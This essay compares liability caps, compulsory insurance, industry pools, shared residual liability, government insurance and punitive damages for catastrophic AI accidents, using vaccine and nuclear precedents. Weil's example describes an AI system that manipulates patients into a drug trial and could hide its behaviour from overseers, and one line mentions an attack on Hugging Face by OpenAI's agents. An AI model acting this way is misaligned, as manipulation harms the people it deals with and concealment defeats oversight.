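Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986 because companies were leaving an established business. The Supreme Court recounted the history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). People filed nine lawsuits against makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers stopped selling the vaccine, and the last one estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales.

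The vaccine makers actually left the market, which is much better evidence than the nuclear companies' warnings. Vaccines also fit the argument about outside benefits, since a vaccinated child is less likely to infect others, who pay nothing for that protection.

The 1986 law did more for injured people than a simple cap would have. They must first claim from a federal programme, which pays without requiring proof of carelessness. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The programme caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 but does not cap payments for medical costs. Claimants who reject its offer can still sue, although the law bars some kinds of claim.

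A fund of this kind works because vaccine injuries are rare and occur at a fairly steady rate. If a vaccine seriously injured one child in a million and each needed $500,000 of care, a tax of 50 cents a dose would cover the cost. Nobody can calculate the equivalent tax for an AI catastrophe, and if one happened early, the fund would be nearly empty. But the vaccine model could suit an AI system that misreads a small, steady share of medical scans. The case for using it would be strong if developers began to withdraw such systems because of lawsuits, as vaccine makers did with vaccines.

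## Could a cap be designed so that the public does not carry the largest losses?

Victims can be sure of full payment under a cap only if someone has agreed to pay for the damage above it. Private insurers can't take on a $1 trillion loss, so rival developers or the government would have to. If the government pays, taxpayers still carry the loss, although the government can charge developers for the cover in advance.

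An example makes the designs easier to compare. A developer has $500 billion in assets that victims could claim, $20 billion of liability insurance and four large rivals. It is liable for an accident that causes $1,000 billion in damage. With no cap and no other scheme, victims would collect $520 billion and bear the remaining $480 billion.

### Compulsory insurance beneath a cap

A developer could probably not buy more than $20 billion of insurance. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a company might reach $20 billion by holding several (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital in total, so a single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of it.

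Trout's 2024 scheme would cap liability at $200 billion and require developers to insure the full amount, but he now thinks insurers could supply only $20 billion of cover. Under that cap, if a developer with $20 billion of cover caused a $1 trillion loss, its insurers would pay $20 billion and the developer would pay $180 billion. Victims would bear the remaining $800 billion, which is $320 billion more than they would bear without the cap.

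Insurance on this scale can do little for the victims of a trillion-dollar accident. Its main value would be in preventing one, if insurers made developers more careful.

### When insurers make firms safer

Insurance can make a firm less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Trout asks when insurers' efforts to make firms more careful outweigh that effect. He first looks for reasons uninsured firms would take too little care, then considers whether insurers have the means and motive to get firms to take more.

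He finds that insurance does the most good when it covers rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders, who can't protect themselves by refusing to buy the product, as customers can, and can only sue. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent releases sometimes leads to more pollution, while cover for disasters such as leaking waste tanks tends to reduce them. Insurers also inspect large corporate customers more closely than small ones, because one inspection can protect a policy worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

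Insurers' record at pricing catastrophes is mixed:

| Risk | How insurers fared |
|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | The business has been profitable. Engineers inspect each plant and adjust its premium, and their ratings agree fairly well with the federal regulator's reports. |
| Cyberattacks | NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet American cyber insurers' losses were only 32% of premiums that year. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic. |
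| Pandemics | Life insurers had planned for one and coped with COVID-19. Insurers that covered interruptions to business had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. |
| Terrorism | Before September 2001, ordinary commercial policies usually included cover at no extra cost. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. |

Trout concludes that insurers price dangers fairly well once they have identified them, but do badly with dangers they have not thought of. He adds that governments and markets did not foresee the 2001 attacks or the lockdowns either.

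Nuclear power is his most detailed example of insurers acting as regulators, but it doesn't show that ordinary insurance is enough. Three Mile Island's operator already had liability insurance when the accident happened there. The industry then founded a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants. A utility must belong to INPO to buy the mutual's policies, and INPO's findings affect the premiums. When warnings at one utility were ignored, INPO passed them to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

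Trout thinks mutuals prevent accidents better than investor-owned insurers do, because the policyholders who own them benefit directly when losses fall. But throughout this period federal regulators could also revoke a nuclear plant's licence, so the industry's safety record can't show what insurers would have achieved alone.

His account of how nuclear insurance began contains errors. He writes that the government first offered licences for commercial reactors in 1946 and that utilities stayed away for lack of insurance. Private firms could not own reactors until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the Price-Anderson Act later amended, as the Federal Register's *Notice of Inquiry on Preparation of Report to Congress* (2021) records. The wrong date barely affects his argument.

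His claim that policymakers forced insurers to cover reactors matters more, because he uses it as a precedent for AI. But insurers had formed their nuclear pools more than a year before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act.

### An insurance mandate for AI developers

Trout expected to find that AI developers needed insurance mainly because they could not pay large court judgments, and was surprised to conclude otherwise. In 2025 he thought a $20 billion judgment could plausibly bankrupt Anthropic. By late November 2026 the company had about ten times that much in cash.

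He now worries more that the race for market share rewards developers for neglecting rare dangers, and that safety research helps competitors as much as the firm that pays for it. One developer's accident could also ruin the industry's reputation. A single insurer covering every developer would have no stake in which of them won the race, so it could demand the same minimum precautions from all of them.

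A weak mandate would achieve little of this. If the law required many AI firms to carry about $100 million of coverage each and let insurers exclude catastrophes, insurers would do so. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Trout would instead require only the leading developers to insure, for $2 billion or more each, against named catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He would not let them use captives to meet the requirement.

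Insurers told him that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, and he doubts that they would offer much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers offer the cover jointly if the developers did not. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. The leading developers could afford that, but the policy would pay only 0.2% of a trillion-dollar loss.

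The main objection is that insurers may not be able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw this lesson from cyber insurance. Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover developers that lack particular safeguards, and that even a crude premium based on a firm's size would discourage reckless expansion. His reply works for safeguards that are known to help, but less well for dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

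A sole insurer could also have a reason to oppose better safety standards. Under negligence law, courts often compare a firm's precautions with normal industry practice, so a new safety test could make every developer that had not adopted it look careless. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which industry practice makes no difference.

### An industry pool with retrospective premiums

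Members of the nuclear industry's liability pool pay only after an accident. To create a pool of the same size, five AI developers would each have to commit about $3 billion, and far more to cover a trillion-dollar accident.

Suppose an accident causes $1 trillion in harm. Insurance covers $20 billion, and each of five developers must pay up to $40 billion into a shared pool, for a total of $200 billion. The developer at fault could pay $500 billion in all. If Congress copied nuclear law and capped liability at the insurance plus the pool, victims would receive $220 billion and go uncompensated for the other $780 billion. The developer at fault would pay its $40 billion share and keep $460 billion. If that developer instead remained liable for the rest, victims would receive $680 billion: $20 billion from insurers, $500 billion from the developer and $160 billion from its rivals.

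The money would arrive slowly. On the nuclear schedule, each rival would pay about $6.3 billion a year and take seven years to finish.

A pool with so few members could also fail when victims needed it. If one company in a pool of five defaults, a fifth of the money is missing, compared with about 1% if one reactor's payment is missing from the nuclear pool. A single accident could hurt every member. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. If governments suspended similar AI models after a disaster, the four rivals would owe $40 billion each just as their revenue collapsed. If two of them could not pay, the total would fall from $160 billion to $80 billion.

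A pool can reduce this risk by collecting money in advance and investing it outside the AI industry. For each developer to save $40 billion over ten years, it would have to contribute $4 billion a year, or about 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The largest developers could afford that, but the fund would be nearly empty if the accident came in the first year. Another option is to require each member to show that it could pay, as the NRC does with reactor operators. Google could point to its advertising business, while a company that sells only AI would need a bank guarantee or other collateral.

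### Making rivals pay the rest

Under shared residual liability, all frontier developers together owe whatever the one at fault can't pay. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) takes the idea from the state funds through which American insurers pay the policyholders of a bankrupt competitor. A formula would set each developer's share using indicators of its risk, such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

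In the example, the developer and its insurers pay $520 billion, and its four rivals owe the other $480 billion. If the formula assigned the rivals 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would owe $192 billion, $144 billion, $96 billion and $48 billion. Victims would be fully compensated if all four could pay. If the smallest rival had only $20 billion, victims would be $28 billion short unless the law required the other rivals to cover the difference.

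Careful developers would have to pay for accidents caused by careless ones. Friedman answers that the public pays for them now, and that rivals are better placed than the public to prevent them. The developer at fault would still lose everything it had before anyone else paid, so it would have as much reason to be careful as before, and its rivals would gain a reason to watch it. Suppose each of a developer's four rivals has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing the accident, and the developer would owe a quarter of the $480 billion. Its bill would average $480 million a year, which could justify substantial spending on shared safety tools and inspections. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on safety practices.

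His answer on who should pay is good, but developers may not monitor one another. They guard the details of their models and, unlike utilities in different regions, compete for the same customers. Trout points out that nuclear operators have had to insure each other through a pool since 1975, yet formed an effective body to police themselves only after Three Mile Island. He expects firms to respond more to premiums they pay every year than to a bill that may never come.

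The suggested formula also measures a developer's size better than its safety. A developer that doubled its safety testing without changing its models or revenue would owe the same share.

Shared liability would make developers slightly less attractive to investors. If any developer's accident could bankrupt all five, each firm's yearly chance of bankruptcy would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. Shareholders would then want an extra 0.4 percentage points of return a year, by the method used earlier for Anthropic. That is five times what a $200 billion cap would save them in the low-risk case, but small compared with the 12% they already want. A start-up would find it harder to bear a share of a bill larger than its whole value, so the law would probably have to exempt small firms or limit what they owe.

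Friedman also considers having rivals start paying before the developer at fault runs out of money, since its failure might interrupt valuable safety work or let a less careful company buy its technology. If rivals started paying at $200 billion, the developer would lose $180 billion, its insurers $20 billion and its rivals $800 billion. This would cap the developer's liability and still compensate victims in full, but it would also weaken the developer's reason to take care. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the developer must repay.

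Even a whole industry can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Five developers with $500 billion each could together pay at most $2.5 trillion, less than a sixth of that.

### The government as insurer of last resort

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, his second paper of 2024, Trout proposes that the government insure developers against the losses that private insurers can't cover. The scheme would work as follows:

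1. Every developer that trains a model above a set amount of computing power must take part.
2. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do, and surveys experts, including the developers, on how likely each one is.
3. The developer pays a fee for each training run, based on the size of the run and the estimated risk.
4. The government covers the developer's liability for uninsurable disasters and spends the fees on public programmes, including safety research.

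If the government covered $800 billion of damage above a $200 billion cap, and a training run had a 0.1% chance of causing it, a fair fee would be $800 million. At a 1% chance the fee would be $8 billion.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would leave a developer's own estimate out when setting its fee, fine developers that colluded, and pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents say that a model is dangerous, but respondents had predicted on average that only 15% would. The score for "dangerous" is the natural logarithm of 30/15, or about 0.69. If the other 70% say "safe" and respondents had predicted 85%, the score for "safe" is the natural logarithm of 70/85, or about −0.19. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so each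 respondent expects their true opinion to be more common than others predict. Each therefore does best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most of the others to do the same.

But honest experts can still be wrong, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median expert estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, while a tenth of the experts put the chance at 25% or more. Existing government schemes have avoided the problem by barely trying to price risk. Under the old nuclear indemnity, an operator could lower its fee only by choosing a smaller reactor.

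Trout replies that a survey would draw on what developers know without making them reveal their secrets, and would cost less than having officials inspect every model. Even a poor estimate could help. In the earlier model of safety spending, a developer with a $200 billion cap spends $0.41 billion a year on safety. If it also paid half the correct fee for the government's $800 billion, it would spend $1.45 billion. The fee has this effect only if it falls when the developer makes its models safer. A fee based mainly on computing power would reward developers for training smaller models, whether or not they were safer.

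Trout would also use the fees to encourage joint research. Under his matching rule, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project with $100 million from one developer would get nothing more from the government, while a project with $25 million from each of four developers would get another $300 million. The rule favours research that several developers think they need.

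The fees would not build a large enough fund to cover a catastrophe. At $800 million a year, they would raise $8 billion in ten years, or 1% of the $800 billion the government had promised, and much of that would already have been spent under Trout's proposal. Taxpayers would therefore bear almost all the cost above the cap when the accident happened. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* questions whether public money should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good. Trout answers that governments can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so they already carry the risk and should charge for it. That is a strong argument for a fee, but it doesn't justify letting the developer keep assets that could have gone to victims.

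*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes a layer of government insurance above private cover, in exchange for premiums or security rules. It cites the Price-Anderson Act as a model and describes the government as paying the top layer of nuclear losses, which has not been true for large reactors since 1982.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Houston law professor Gabriel Weil opposes any cap. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that a nuclear-style cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. He wants liability to prevent catastrophes, because regulators know how to make reactors safe but have no comparable rules for advanced AI. He would make developers strictly liable for the harm they cause and add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become an uninsurable one.

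In his example, a company uses an AI system to recruit patients for a drug trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover those injuries. Punitive damages would also make the company pay for the danger that the accident revealed, since a more capable system might have hidden its behaviour until it could do much more harm.

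The size of each punitive award depends on how many near misses occur for every catastrophe. In the running example, victims of the catastrophe can't collect $480 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses, punitive damages of $480 million per near miss would make developers pay that sum in advance. If there are only 10, each award would have to be $48 billion, more than twice what insurers could cover. Weil accepts that his plan would probably fail to prevent the most extreme risks if near misses were that rare. Nobody knows the true ratio. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might count as a near miss.

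Punitive damages normally go to the people who sued over the earlier accidents, so victims of the catastrophe would receive none of this money and the $480 billion would remain unpaid.

Courts may also refuse to award damages for a disaster that did not happen. Trout argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also expects courts' estimates of the risk to vary so much that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. For a near miss that did $10 million of harm, a court might then award $90 million in punitive damages, less than a fifth of the $480 million needed.

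As a partial reply, Weil's side can point out that punitive damages are an established remedy, and that in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) the Supreme Court upheld a very large award partly because of the harm the defendant's plan could have done. But that case involved a deliberate scheme against a particular company, not a small chance of catastrophe for strangers. Congress could instead set a penalty for near misses by statute. The penalty would work much like Trout's fee, except that developers would pay it after a near miss instead of before training.

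### Which designs need a cap?

The table applies each design to the $1,000 billion accident and assumes that everyone who owes money can pay. The last column uses the earlier model of safety spending. It assumes that premiums and fees fall as the developer becomes safer, and that the government's fees and Weil's punitive damages are set correctly. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Design | Insurers pay | Developer at fault pays | Rivals pay | Government pays | Unpaid | Developer's yearly safety budget |
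|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance, $200 billion cap | 20 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 0.41 |
| Compulsory insurance, no cap | 20 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 480 | 1.28 |
| Industry pool, $220 billion cap | 20 | 40 | 160 | 0 | 780 | 0 |
| Industry pool, no cap | 20 | 500 | 160 | 0 | 320 | 1.28 |
| Shared residual liability, no cap | 20 | 500 | 480 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Government insurance above a $200 billion cap | 20 | 180 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 2.16 |
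| Weil's punitive damages, no cap | 20 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 480 | 2.16 |

None of these designs needs a cap on victims' total claims. Policy limits already protect insurers, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) counts them as part of a bounded maximum loss, one of its six tests for whether a risk is insurable. An industry pool needs a limit on what each rival contributes, so that one accident does not bankrupt them all. The developer at fault can still be liable for the rest. Weil's plan would fail under a low cap because developers would no longer have to pay for the dangers he wants them to prevent.

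Government insurance needs a threshold for paying out, which could be a cap or the point at which the developer and its rivals have paid all they owe. In the example, insurers, the developer and the pool could pay $680 billion before the government paid anything. Taxpayers would still face a very large loss, but it would be $320 billion instead of $800 billion. If the accident had a 0.1% chance of happening, the fair fee would fall from $800 million to $320 million.
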